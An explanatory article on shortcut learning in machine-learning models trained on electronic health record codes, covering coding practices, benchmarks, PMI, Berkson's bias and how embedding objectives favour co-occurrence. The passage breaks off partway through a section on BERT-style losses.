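# Shortcut learning from diagnosis co-occurrence in medical prediction models

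## What do prediction models learn from when they read medical codes?

A patient's electronic health record (EHR) stores their history of diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and visits. Much of that history consists of medical codes, which are standard identifiers such as E11.9, the code for type 2 diabetes without complications in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Researchers train machine-learning models on these codes to predict what will happen to a patient next, such as a new disease, death or a return to hospital. A model can score well by learning which codes tend to appear together in patients' histories, without representing what the codes stand for. This is harmless as long as the same codes keep appearing together, but they may not at another hospital or in another year.

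Machine-learning researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a model's reliance on easy correlations between input and target that hold in the training data but may not hold where the model is used. In a well-known example from chest X-rays, a classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to detect the chest tube that doctors often use to treat the condition, and may then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

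### A patient as a list of codes

Here is an invented patient, as a model might receive her.

| Date | Code | Coding system | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2021 | E11.9 | ICD-10 (diagnoses) | Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications |
| 4 March 2021 | 4548-4 | LOINC (laboratory tests) | Haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar |
| 4 March 2021 | 6809 | RxNorm (drugs) | Metformin |
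| 9 September 2022 | I10 | ICD-10 | Essential hypertension |
| 9 September 2022 | 29046 | RxNorm | Lisinopril |
| 17 January 2024 | 93306 | CPT (procedures) | Echocardiogram |
| 17 January 2024 | 4603 | RxNorm | Furosemide |
| 17 January 2024 | I50.9 | ICD-10 | Heart failure, unspecified |

Many models never receive the last column. They get each code as an atomic code token, a bare symbol, so nothing in 6809 and E11.9 links metformin to diabetes. *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique* (Steinberg, Jung and colleagues, 2020) put 3.4 million Stanford patient records into roughly this form: a sequence of days, each with an unordered set of codes. It kept the 21,664 codes that occurred in at least 25 patients' records and left out test results. Its models could therefore use the fact that someone had ordered a haemoglobin A1c test, but not the result.

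Diagnosis dates are less reliable than they look. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, point out that coders typically assign hospital diagnosis codes for reimbursement after the patient has gone home, and do not note when the doctor reached the diagnosis. In the United States, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, certified coders read the chart at the end of a stay and pick the ICD codes. Those codes then determine a payment group, and Medicare has paid hospitals on this basis since 1983. These payment incentives affect which codes are recorded. Albu and colleagues list undercoding, upcoding (recording a more serious or better-paid condition than the chart supports) and codes for conditions that a doctor only considered. An emergency visit may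 carry only the presenting complaint, while a hospital stay may list every chronic disease the patient has.

Elsewhere, clinicians assign the codes themselves, between other duties. In Tasmania's four public emergency departments, any clinician can code any patient's visit, and the software requires a code before discharge. Two reviewers checked 300 of these visits for *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (Tran, Tham and colleagues, 2026). Of the 208 visits on which the reviewers agreed, 66.8% had the correct code, 4.3% had a clearly wrong one, and more than half of the rest had a code too general to be useful for audit or research.

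*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results at a Toronto children's hospital and at Stanford's paediatric and adult hospitals. It covered seven conditions that a laboratory result can confirm or rule out, such as anaemia and low platelets. On average, the codes caught only about 20% of the admissions with the abnormal result (a sensitivity of 0.20), though they seldom appeared without it (a specificity of 0.98). The presence of a code is therefore much more informative than its absence. The difference between the two children's hospitals is more troubling for anyone who wants to move a model from one hospital to another. By a common laboratory threshold, 11.9% of Toronto admissions and 15.6% of Stanford's had low platelets, but the corresponding diagnosis code appeared in 0.3% of admissions in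 Toronto and 8.7% at Stanford. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called a distribution shift, and here most of it comes from coding habits.

Drug and test codes have better timestamps, but they also record decisions about care. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when staff order a laboratory test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does, because they order tests at odd hours for patients they are worried about.

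### The datasets that recur

Most published work draws on a few sources. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than forty thousand critical-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which covers emergency as well as intensive-care patients at the same hospital. *M3* reports that the current release holds about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations. PhysioNet, which distributes both datasets, files MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes under hospital billing information.

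Intensive care records cover only a small part of a patient's medical history. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark built from Stanford records that cover patients' care across all departments. It includes only 6,739 patients, but has 41.6 million coded events and about 95 times as many encounters per patient as MIMIC-IV. Wornow and colleagues selected the patients to suit the benchmark's 15 prediction tasks, so the sample does not represent the hospital's population.

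UK Biobank is a research cohort of about half a million British volunteers. It reports holding coded hospital data for all of them and coded data from general practitioners, up to 2016 or 2017, for 230,000. In February, UK Biobank (2026) announced that the British government had agreed to let it add general-practice codes for participants in England.

### What the models predict, and how researchers score them

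In every task, the model receives the codes recorded up to a chosen moment and predicts something about a later period. In next-visit diagnosis, it predicts the set of diagnosis codes at the patient's next visit. Disease onset tasks cover one condition at a time. In EHRSHOT, for example, the model predicts whether a patient will receive a first diagnosis of a condition such as lupus or pancreatic cancer within a year. Steinberg and colleagues predict death during a hospital stay from the record at admission, and readmission within 30 days from the record at discharge. In drug recommendation, the model predicts which drugs go with the patient's current diagnoses. The name is slightly misleading, because the target is what the doctor prescribed, whether or not it was a good choice.

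If a model's target is itself a diagnosis code, a correct prediction tells us what a coder or clinician will enter, with all the habits described above. In *Med-BERT*, Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2020) criticize earlier work for using such targets. They define their own two outcomes, pancreatic cancer and heart failure in people with diabetes, by rules that can also draw on prescriptions, test values and the timing and number of codes.

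Two scores appear throughout the literature, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by their risk of heart failure, and only the patients ranked second and fourth go on to develop it. Pairing each of the two cases with each of the eight non-cases gives 16 pairs. The second-ranked patient is above seven non-cases and the fourth-ranked patient is above six, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The AUPRC measures how many false alarms come with the true ones. It is usually calculated by taking the share of cases among the patients ranked so far, each time a case appears in the list, and averaging those shares. Here the share is one in two at second place and two in four at fourth,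 so the AUPRC is 0.5. Chance is 0.2, the share of cases among all ten patients.

Replacing each healthy patient in the ranking with 100 healthy patients makes the disease rare and moves the two cases to places 101 and 202. The AUROC is still 0.81, but the AUPRC falls to about 0.01, against a chance level of 0.0025. A clinic that followed up the top 202 patients would find two cases. Positive labels are also rare in EHRSHOT's test set for coeliac disease, where they make up 21 of 2,222 labels and put the chance AUPRC at about 0.009. Those 21 labels belong to just 13 patients, so a handful of people can greatly change a model's score on that task.

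### Four kinds of model

The simplest models use counts of how often each code occurs in a patient's history. Steinberg and colleagues also tried separate counts for the last 30 days, 30 to 180 days ago, 180 to 365 days ago and anything earlier, which preserves rough timing. Logistic regression multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees instead build many small decision trees in turn, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left, so they can pick up combinations of codes, such as metformin together with an echocardiogram.

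The other three kinds use embeddings. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a model uses to represent a code, a text or a whole patient. Training adjusts the numbers, and codes that appear in similar contexts usually end up with similar vectors. BERT-style models are named after BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Med-BERT applies this method to the diagnosis codes of 28.5 million patients. During training, a code chosen as a target is replaced with a blank 80% of the time, replaced with a random code 10% of the time, and otherwise left unchanged. The model must recover the original from the codes before and after it. In a second training task, the model predicts whether the patient ever spent more than a week in hospital. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of patients with known outcomes. When Rasmy and colleagues added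 Med-BERT to three existing neural networks, AUROC rose by 2% to 7%.

In next-event pretraining, a model learns to predict each event in a record from the events before it, and researchers then adapt it to a specific task. CLMBR, the model of Steinberg and colleagues, predicts one day at a time. It calculates the probability of a record with days d₁ to d_N as the product of p(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁), the probability of each day given all earlier days. Within a day, it estimates a probability p(c) for every code c in the vocabulary, then multiplies p(c) for the codes that occurred and 1 − p(c) for those that did not. This treats codes on the same day as independent given the past. Steinberg and colleagues concede that this assumption is probably false, since some codes are strongly associated within a visit, but report that the method works well in practice. Its successor CLMBR-T-base, which Wornow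 and colleagues trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients and released with EHRSHOT, predicts one code at a time.

Newer models of this type also take in test results. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of encoding them, either as a single token such as "glucose, in this range" or as separate tokens for the test and its value. The single token gave a higher AUROC on 73 of 74 tasks, apparently because the model did not have to learn from limited data which value belonged to which test.

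The fourth kind of model reads codes as words. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) replaced every code with its description, such as "acetaminophen 325 MG Oral Tablet", and wrote each patient out as a plain list with the most recent occurrence of each code. A general-purpose language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned the list into one embedding, and a logistic regression made the prediction from it. The language model was not pretrained on private patient records, so anything it contributes about a drug such as metformin comes from ordinary text. A related language model that answered yes or no directly, without an embedding or any examples, reached an AUROC of only 0.61 on EHRSHOT.

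Researchers can also give models knowledge about codes from outside the records. An ontology is a curated hierarchy of medical concepts and their relations. SNOMED CT is a large one. ICD has a simpler hierarchy, in which type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis sits under type 1 diabetes, which sits under diabetes in general. Count models often use such a hierarchy through ontology expansion, which also counts each code towards the broader codes above it, so that two patients with different diabetes codes share at least one entry. A knowledge graph links entities by many types of relation, such as "treats", which links metformin to type 2 diabetes.

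### How the four compare on accuracy

Hegselmann and colleagues tested three of the four kinds of model on the same EHRSHOT tasks. With all the training examples, boosted trees on counts reached an average AUROC of 0.777, while CLMBR-T-base and the language model both reached 0.769. The count model's lead was larger for new diagnoses, where it scored 0.758, compared with 0.707 for CLMBR-T-base and 0.714 for the language model. Pretraining helps most when there are few examples. Wornow and colleagues found that CLMBR-T-base beat a simpler count model in all four groups of tasks with up to 64 positive examples, but fell behind it on new diagnoses when there were more. One explanation they offer is that a few codes may correlate so strongly with a diagnosis that a simple tree finds them immediately.

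The ranking changed in UK Biobank. CLMBR-T-base has a fixed vocabulary from Stanford, and only 16% of UK Biobank's 50,702 codes had a counterpart in it. The language model, which can use any code that has a name, scored 0.751, against 0.736 for CLMBR-T-base and 0.708 for the counts. When Hegselmann and colleagues restricted the language model to the codes that CLMBR-T-base could also use, its score fell to 0.743, so about half of its lead came from the additional codes.

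These results all measure accuracy. Apart from an ontology and some test values, the count model at the top of the EHRSHOT table used only which codes occurred, how often and when. It still matched a model that had descriptions of every code, which suggests that models can score well on these benchmarks by relying heavily on co-occurrence, the recording of codes in the same visit or history. The results do not show what the language model did with the descriptions.

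## How does co-occurrence differ from a semantic relation?

A semantic relation follows from what two clinical entities are. Type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, metformin treats it, and nerve damage is one of its complications. Each of these relations has a type and a direction (metformin treats diabetes, but diabetes doesn't treat metformin), and each would still hold if hospitals changed their coding software. Co-occurrence is a count of how often two codes appear together, with no type or direction. It depends on which patients came in, what their doctors looked for and what the coders entered.

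Finlayson, LePendu and Shah (2014), in *Building the graph of medicine from millions of clinical narratives*, counted how often pairs of medical terms appear together in the notes of 261,397 Stanford patients, over periods from a single day to the whole record. They point out that hypertension co-occurs with lisinopril because lisinopril treats it, and with diabetes because many patients have both. The counts alone do not distinguish a treatment from a coexisting disease.

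### Why two codes appear together

*Defining Comorbidity* (Valderas, Starfield and colleagues, 2009) reviews the ways one patient can come to have two diseases. The table below draws on its list and adds reasons related to drugs, coding and billing.

| Why the codes appear together | Example | Semantic relation |
|---|---|---|
| One disease causes the other | Diabetes and diabetic nerve damage | "Is a complication of" |
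| A treatment causes a disease | An anticoagulant and bleeding in the gut | "Can cause" |
| Linked risk factors | Chronic lung disease and liver disease | None |
| A treatment and its indication | Lisinopril and hypertension | "Treats" |
| Screening | Diabetes and an unrelated eye disease | None |
| Coding and billing rules | An operation and its anaesthetic | Varies |
| Selection into hospital | Two unrelated illnesses that both lead to admission | None |
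| Chance | Type 2 diabetes and eczema | None |

Two diseases can occur in the same person by chance. In an example from Valderas and colleagues, about 4% of people have type 2 diabetes and 5% have eczema, so 0.2% would have both even if the diseases were unrelated. Only a clear departure from that figure needs explaining. One common explanation is linked risk factors. For example, smoking causes lung disease, drinking causes liver disease, and people who smoke tend to drink more. Sometimes two codes are signs of a third condition that nobody has coded yet. Hypertension and chronic headaches, for instance, may both come from a pheochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland.

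Most people with diabetes have regular eye screening, so their doctors are more likely to find eye diseases that diabetes did not cause. Diabetes then raises the chance that a patient's record contains the code for such a disease, but not the chance that the patient has it.

Coding rules can almost require two diagnoses to be recorded together. ICD-9, the older version of the diagnosis codes, had a code for enlarged veins in the gullet "in diseases classified elsewhere". Coders had to enter the underlying disease first, which is often cirrhosis of the liver. In *Medical Test-free Disease Detection Based on Big Data*, Zhao, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the diagnoses of 61,191 MIMIC-IV patients, using 2,000 diagnosis codes, then tested whether it could recover codes they had hidden. For one patient, it ranked cirrhosis and this vein code first and second. They take this as a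 sign that the model recognizes how diseases of an organ are related. The two diseases are linked, but a model that had learned only the coding rule would produce the same ranking.

Coding rules can also prevent related diagnoses from being recorded together. Under the American version of ICD-10, coders are not supposed to record type 1 and type 2 diabetes for the same visit. ICD-10 also has hierarchical rules about which mental disorders a doctor may diagnose together, according to *Psychiatric comorbidity*. A large Danish register study that did not apply those rules found that every mental disorder was associated with a higher risk of every other.

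To separate causal pairs of diagnoses from coincidental ones, *Comorbidity in primary care* draws on the nine criteria that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. They include the strength of the association, its consistency across populations, the order of events, a dose-response relationship and biological plausibility. A co-occurrence count from one hospital provides evidence only of the association's strength. Counts from several hospitals would add evidence of consistency, and dated records would add the order of events, as long as the counting method preserves it. Evidence of plausibility has to come from outside the records.

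### Pointwise mutual information

To find out whether two codes appear together more often than chance would predict, researchers commonly use pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of visits with code a, p(b) is the share with code b, and p(a, b) is the share with both. If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so the ratio is 1 and PMI is 0.

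In a hypothetical set of 10,000 visits, 3,000 have a code for hypertension, 2,500 have one for hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fat in the blood) and 1,500 have both. If the codes were independent, we would expect both on 0.3 × 0.25 × 10,000 = 750 visits. The actual number is twice that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 2, or about 0.69. Finlayson and colleagues use the same ratio without the logarithm, which they call lift. These counts would give the same PMI and lift whether one condition caused the other, both resulted from age and diet, or the hospital's software suggested the two codes together.

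The textbook chapter *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* describes PMI's weakness with rare events. If two codes each appear only once in the 10,000 visits, both on the same visit, their PMI is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, even though the evidence comes from a single patient.

Codes that mean nearly the same thing cause a different problem. Suppose two codes for heart failure each appear on 50 of the 10,000 visits but never on the same one, because a coder picks one or the other. Then p(a, b) is 0 and their PMI is minus infinity, the lowest possible score. In practice, researchers usually replace negative values with 0, because negative PMI is unreliable without enormous amounts of data. The two heart failure codes then get the same score as two unrelated codes. The data could hardly distinguish these cases, because two unrelated codes this rare would be expected to appear together on only 0.25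 visits.

Such pairs are common in real records. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, and MIMIC-IV contains codes from both. A sudden worsening of chronic systolic heart failure is coded as 428.23 in ICD-9 and I50.23 in ICD-10, and a single hospital stay normally uses only one version. Yet Zhao and colleagues' model includes both codes in its top five predictions for one patient, so one diagnosis takes up two of the five places.

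### How shared contexts help

A model can connect two codes that never appear together if they appear with the same other codes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, distinguish two kinds of co-occurrence between words. "Wrote" has first-order co-occurrence with "book" because they often appear near each other. It has second-order co-occurrence with "said" because they have similar neighbours. The same distinction applies to codes. Here are invented counts for the two heart failure codes and, for contrast, an eczema code, each with 50 visits.

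| Code | Visits with furosemide | Visits with an echocardiogram | Visits with metformin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, first code | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Heart failure, second code | 38 | 32 | 12 |
| Eczema | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Each row is a vector, and the usual way to compare two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the two heart failure codes this gives 2,600 / (50.99 × 51.11), or 0.998. For the first heart failure code and eczema it is 0.41. Real systems do this with thousands of columns, usually after converting the counts to PMI and compressing them. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that the popular word2vec method comes close to doing this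 conversion and compression implicitly.

The recovery is only partial, because codes can share contexts without sharing a meaning. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* trained word2vec on health records and listed the codes closest to diabetes. Uncontrolled type 2 diabetes came first, with a similarity of 0.91, followed by hyperlipidaemia (0.82), which was slightly ahead of type 1 diabetes (0.80). For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a history of asbestos exposure (0.86) was closer than a sudden worsening of COPD itself (0.81). These lists might be good enough for finding similar patients, but they would be a poor guide to what kind of thing each code stands for.

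### How admission to hospital creates associations

Selection into hospital can create an association between two unrelated diseases. The effect is named after Joseph Berkson, who described it in the 1940s. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, diseases A and B each affect 10% of the population, independently. A person with only one of the diseases is admitted with probability 0.2. A person with both is admitted with probability 0.36 (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), because each disease has a separate 0.2 chance of leading to admission. A person with neither is admitted with probability 0.01.

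| | People in the town | Chance of admission | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 0.36 | 36 |
| Only A | 900 | 0.20 | 180 |
| Only B | 900 | 0.20 | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0.01 | 81 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of having B among people with A to the odds among people without A. In the town it is (100/900) / (900/8,100) = 1, so knowing whether someone has A doesn't help predict whether they have B. Among inpatients it is (36/180) / (180/81) = 0.09. Of the inpatients with A, 17% also have B, compared with 69% of those without A. A patient who doesn't have A must be in hospital for some other reason, and B is the most likely one.

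A model trained on this hospital's records would therefore learn that A strongly lowers the probability of B, which is true for the inpatients but false for everyone else in town. The PMI of the two diseases among the inpatients is about −1. A method that replaces negative PMI values with 0 would miss this pattern, but a logistic regression or a boosted tree would learn it.

Valderas and colleagues describe Berkson's observation differently: clusters of diseases are more frequent among people who seek care than in the general population. The example fits this description too. Of the 477 inpatients, 36 (7.5%) have both diseases, compared with 1% of the town. The combination is more common in hospital, even though an inpatient with one disease is less likely to have the other.

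Selection can also create a positive association. The odds ratio among inpatients equals the population odds ratio multiplied by the admission probabilities for "both" and "neither" and divided by those for the two single diseases. In the example above, that factor is (0.36 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.09. If either disease alone led to admission with probability 0.05 and the combination with probability 0.5, perhaps because doctors treat patients with only one of the diseases at home, the factor would be 2. The sign of the association depends on who gets admitted, so it can differ between hospitals.

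### Similarity and relatedness

Researchers who study word meaning distinguish similarity from relatedness. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of coffee and a cup, which are related because people drink coffee from cups, but not similar, because one is a drink and the other a manufactured object. In medicine, two names for high blood pressure are similar, while diabetes and the nerve damage it causes are related. Terms can be related through a semantic relation such as "treats", or only because they often appear in the same situation.

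The distance within which two items count as co-occurring affects whether an embedding captures similarity or relatedness. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools when the window was two words on either side, but Harry Potter words such as "Dumbledore" when it was five. A patient's visit or history is a very wide window by this standard, so one would expect embeddings from records to lean towards relatedness.

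In *A Common Pipeline for Harmonizing Electronic Health Record Data for Translational Research*, Gronsbell, Panickan and colleagues (2025) directly compare embeddings made from records with embeddings made from text. They introduce PEHRT, a set of tools for combining records from different hospitals, and test it on data from five American health systems, the largest with 12.6 million patients. To make embeddings from records, they count the patients who have both codes in a pair within a set period, such as 30 days, convert the counts to PMI with negative values set to 0, and compress the table into 500 numbers for each code. They report that the length of the period generally matters little. A further step combines the tables from the five systems. To make embeddings from text, they give the name of each code to a language model. The models include CODER, built for medical terms, and a general-purpose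 embedding model from OpenAI.

The test pairs come largely from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an American thesaurus that links medical vocabularies. Similar pairs include near-equivalent terms and close neighbours in a coding hierarchy, such as bipolar disorder and depression. Related pairs have links such as "cause of", "may treat" or "differential diagnosis", which joins diseases that doctors must tell apart. Gronsbell and colleagues calculated how often a known pair had a higher cosine similarity than a random pair. This proportion is an AUROC, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

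| | Records | Text (CODER) | Text (OpenAI) | Records and CODER combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs, AUROC | 0.916 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.966 |
| Related pairs, AUROC | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| Matching local laboratory codes to standard ones, correct on first guess | 0.2% | 30.8% | 49.3% | 23.6% |
| Choosing codes relevant to a disease, average rank correlation | 0.420 | 0.296 | 0.407 | 0.432 |

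Text models do better than records on similarity, as expected. On relatedness, the records score slightly higher than CODER but lower than OpenAI's model, so text can capture relatedness too. Results also depend heavily on the choice of text model. BioBERT, an older model trained on biomedical articles, scored 0.537 on similar pairs and 0.477 on related ones, about as well as guessing.

The third row shows the near-synonym problem on a large scale. The Veterans Health Administration has thousands of its own codes, many of them for laboratory tests that also have a standard code. Embeddings from records ranked the right counterpart first once in 500 attempts and placed it in the top 20 only 8.7% of the time, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's model. Shared contexts may well place a blood test near other blood tests for the same sort of patient, but that isn't enough to pick out the one that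 measures the same substance. Adding the records to CODER's embeddings made CODER worse at this task.

Embeddings built from records do best in the fourth row. For each of 11 diseases, Gronsbell and colleagues compared how close other codes were to the disease with relevance scores from GPT-4, a language model. The record embeddings matched those scores better than CODER did on all 11 diseases and better than OpenAI's model did on eight, though the average lead over OpenAI's model was small. GPT-4 learned from text, which if anything should have favoured the text embeddings. A disease's complications, tests and drugs often have names unlike its own, but they appear with it repeatedly in the records.

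The quality of embeddings learned from records depends on the number of records. Embeddings from MIMIC-IV alone scored 0.710 on similar pairs and 0.721 on related ones, while those from Mass General Brigham, with 2.5 million patients, scored 0.943 and 0.864. Scores for text embeddings on similar pairs hardly varied between institutions, because these embeddings did not use the institutions' data.

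Beam, Kompa and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data*, compared embeddings from the insurance claims of 60 million Americans with embeddings from 1.7 million journal articles. They measured the share of known relationships that each set could detect while accepting 5% of random pairs by mistake. For diseases that commonly accompany each other, the best result was 0.73 from claims and 0.59 from articles. For causes and their effects, it was 0.56 from claims and 0.83 from articles. Most concepts appeared in only one of the sources, so the two sets were tested on partly different relationships, and the exact gaps deserve little weight. The direction of the differences makes sense, though, because a claims database records which diseases people have at the same time, while medical articles discuss what causes them.

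All these scores describe what the embeddings contain, but a prediction model may use only part of it. Gronsbell and colleagues also used codes selected with the embeddings to predict disability in multiple sclerosis and time to nursing home admission or death in Alzheimer's disease. Selections based on the combined records gave the most accurate models. This result doesn't show whether the models would be as accurate in a hospital with different practices.

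### When is a co-occurrence a shortcut?

Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on whether it still holds in a different setting, so semantic relations are not always safe to learn from and other co-occurrences are not always shortcuts.

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) makes this precise with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two variables tend to be associated if an open path connects them. A path may run directly from cause to effect. It may also run through a common cause, and such a path is open unless the analysis holds that cause fixed. A path through a common effect is normally closed, but it opens if the data include only cases with that effect.

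Bellamy and colleagues give the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken at four hospitals. The infection clouds the lungs, and the path connecting cloudiness to the disease is the same in every hospital. Some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others and print their own watermark on each image, so the watermark predicts the disease in these four hospitals but is useless in a fifth. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature a shortcut if at least one of the open paths between it and the target is not conserved between training and use. If all the open paths are conserved, the feature is a legitimate predictor. A feature with no open path to the target, such as the number of ribs, is irrelevant, and a model will learn to ignore it given enough data. More data from the same hospitals won't remove a shortcut, because the association is real in those hospitals.

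By this definition, hypertension and hyperlipidaemia are fair predictors of each other. Neither is a kind of the other or a treatment for it, but they occur together partly because of age, weight and diet, and these shared causes operate almost everywhere. Diabetes is linked to unrelated eye disease through routine eye examinations, so the association becomes a shortcut if someone moves the model to a health system without them. In Berkson's example, A and B both affect admission, so training on inpatients creates an association between them. That association is legitimate for later patients of the same hospital as long as its admission policy stays the same, but it is a shortcut for patients at a general practice.

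A model can make wrong predictions even when it relies on a true semantic relation. Semaglutide treats type 2 diabetes, which was its only approved use when the US regulator first approved it in 2017. A semaglutide prescription was then close to proof of diabetes. In 2021 the regulator also approved the drug for weight loss, and many people without diabetes began to take it. Semaglutide still treats diabetes, but a model trained on records from 2019 would overestimate how many of today's users have the disease. For the relation to be useful, the model must also account for people who take the drug for other reasons.

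Bellamy and colleagues admit that their scheme is informal, since they don't define how much a path may change and still count as conserved. This matters for medical codes because the last step of nearly every path, from the illness to the entry in the record, varies at least slightly between hospitals. The low-platelet codes at Toronto and Stanford are an extreme case. Bellamy and colleagues also argue that only causal knowledge can separate shortcuts from legitimate features, and that developers should remove the shortcuts before training, for instance by cropping out the watermarks. A coding habit that affects thousands of codes is harder to remove than a watermark. Another approach they discuss, invariant risk minimization, trains a model on data from several settings and looks for features that predict the target in the same way in all of them. It should discard shortcuts without anyone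 drawing the diagram, but it needs data from settings that differ in the right ways.

Arguably, relying on co-occurrence is not a problem as long as the setting stays the same, because prediction, unlike deciding on a treatment, does not then require an understanding of causes. If two codes occurred together last year and will do so next year, a model can use one to predict the other, whatever the reason. Bellamy and colleagues' definition implies the same, since without a new setting there are no broken paths and so no shortcuts.

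A stronger version of the objection is that causal knowledge may not help even when the setting changes. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and other fields, each with data from several domains. Models that used every available feature predicted better than models restricted to causes of the target, both in the original domain and in new ones. This is good evidence against discarding every feature that isn't a cause, but weaker evidence against the idea of a shortcut, because a feature can be stable without being a cause. For example, clouded lungs are an effect of COVID-19, so a model restricted to causes would lose one of its best predictors.

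The disagreement is then about how much settings change in practice. If a hospital trains a model on its own records and uses it on the following month's patients, relying on co-occurrence carries little risk, at least until the hospital adopts a new coding system, changes its admission policy or starts to prescribe an old drug for a new purpose. If a model is meant for many hospitals, some of these differences will already exist between them when it is deployed.

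## Why does training on codes favour co-occurrence?

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the records. The vector of an atomic code token starts out random, so before training, the vector for 6809 (metformin) is no more likely to be close to the one for E11.9 (type 2 diabetes) than to the one for a broken wrist. Training would produce an equally good model if every code were consistently swapped with another throughout the dataset, so that 6809 stood for a wrist X-ray, for example. Everything the model learns about metformin therefore comes from where 6809 appears in patients' records.

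Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* that atomic tokens also hide the ICD hierarchy, even though a code's first three characters show its category. A model then has to learn from the records that two codes in the same category are related.

### Skip-gram and the PMI matrix

Skip-gram, a form of word2vec, trains the vector of each word to predict the words near it. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Medical Concepts*, adapted it to medical visits, on the principle that codes in the same visit "should predict each other". For one visit, the loss is

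loss = −Σ log p(cⱼ | cᵢ), summed over every ordered pair of different codes in the visit,

where p(cⱼ | cᵢ) = exp(vⱼ · vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ · vᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the vector of code cᵢ, the dot product vⱼ · vᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and k runs over the whole vocabulary. A visit with eight codes gives 56 ordered pairs. The loss treats every pair the same, whether it consists of diabetes and metformin or of two codes that the billing software always enters together. Choi and colleagues add a second term for predicting the codes of neighbouring visits. An earlier model, *Doctor AI* (2015), put the codes of each visit in random order and applied skip-gram to the five codes on either side. Hypertension, obesity and hyperlipidaemia ended up with similar vectors, as one would expect of conditions that so often share a visit.

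Scoring the whole vocabulary for every pair is slow, so a common version of skip-gram uses negative sampling. For each real pair of codes a and b, it also draws k random codes r, and the model learns to tell the real pair from the random ones:

loss = −log σ(a · b) − Σ log σ(−a · r), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Levy and Goldberg derived the dot product that minimises this loss. Suppose a pair appears 1,500 times among the real pairs and 750 times among an equal number of random ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 1,500/2,250, or two thirds. The function σ gives two thirds when the dot product is ln(1,500/750), or 0.69. This value is the logarithm of how often the pair appears relative to chance, which is its PMI. With k random pairs for each real one, the best dot product is PMI − ln k. Skip-gram thus factorises a PMI matrix, meaning that it fits short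 vectors whose dot products reproduce a table of the PMI of every pair.

The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to vary independently of the others. With shorter vectors, some pairs get the wrong value, and the loss penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers, and the results were 6% to 39% away from the optimum.

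Because of this link, researchers can skip the neural network and factorise the matrix directly, as Beam and colleagues did with insurance claims. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (2025) does the same with codes that appear within 30 days of each other. Newer models still build the matrix into their training, so co-occurrence is explicitly part of what they learn to reproduce. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) calculates positive PMI from codes that share a patient in its pretraining data. One model that Thukral and colleagues tested starts from a graph that joins codes with high PMI, and learns vectors with a loss of the same form as negative sampling.

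### Hidden codes and next events

BERT-style models learn by recovering hidden codes. Their loss is

loss = −Σ log p(cᵢ | the rest of the record), summed over the hidden codes.

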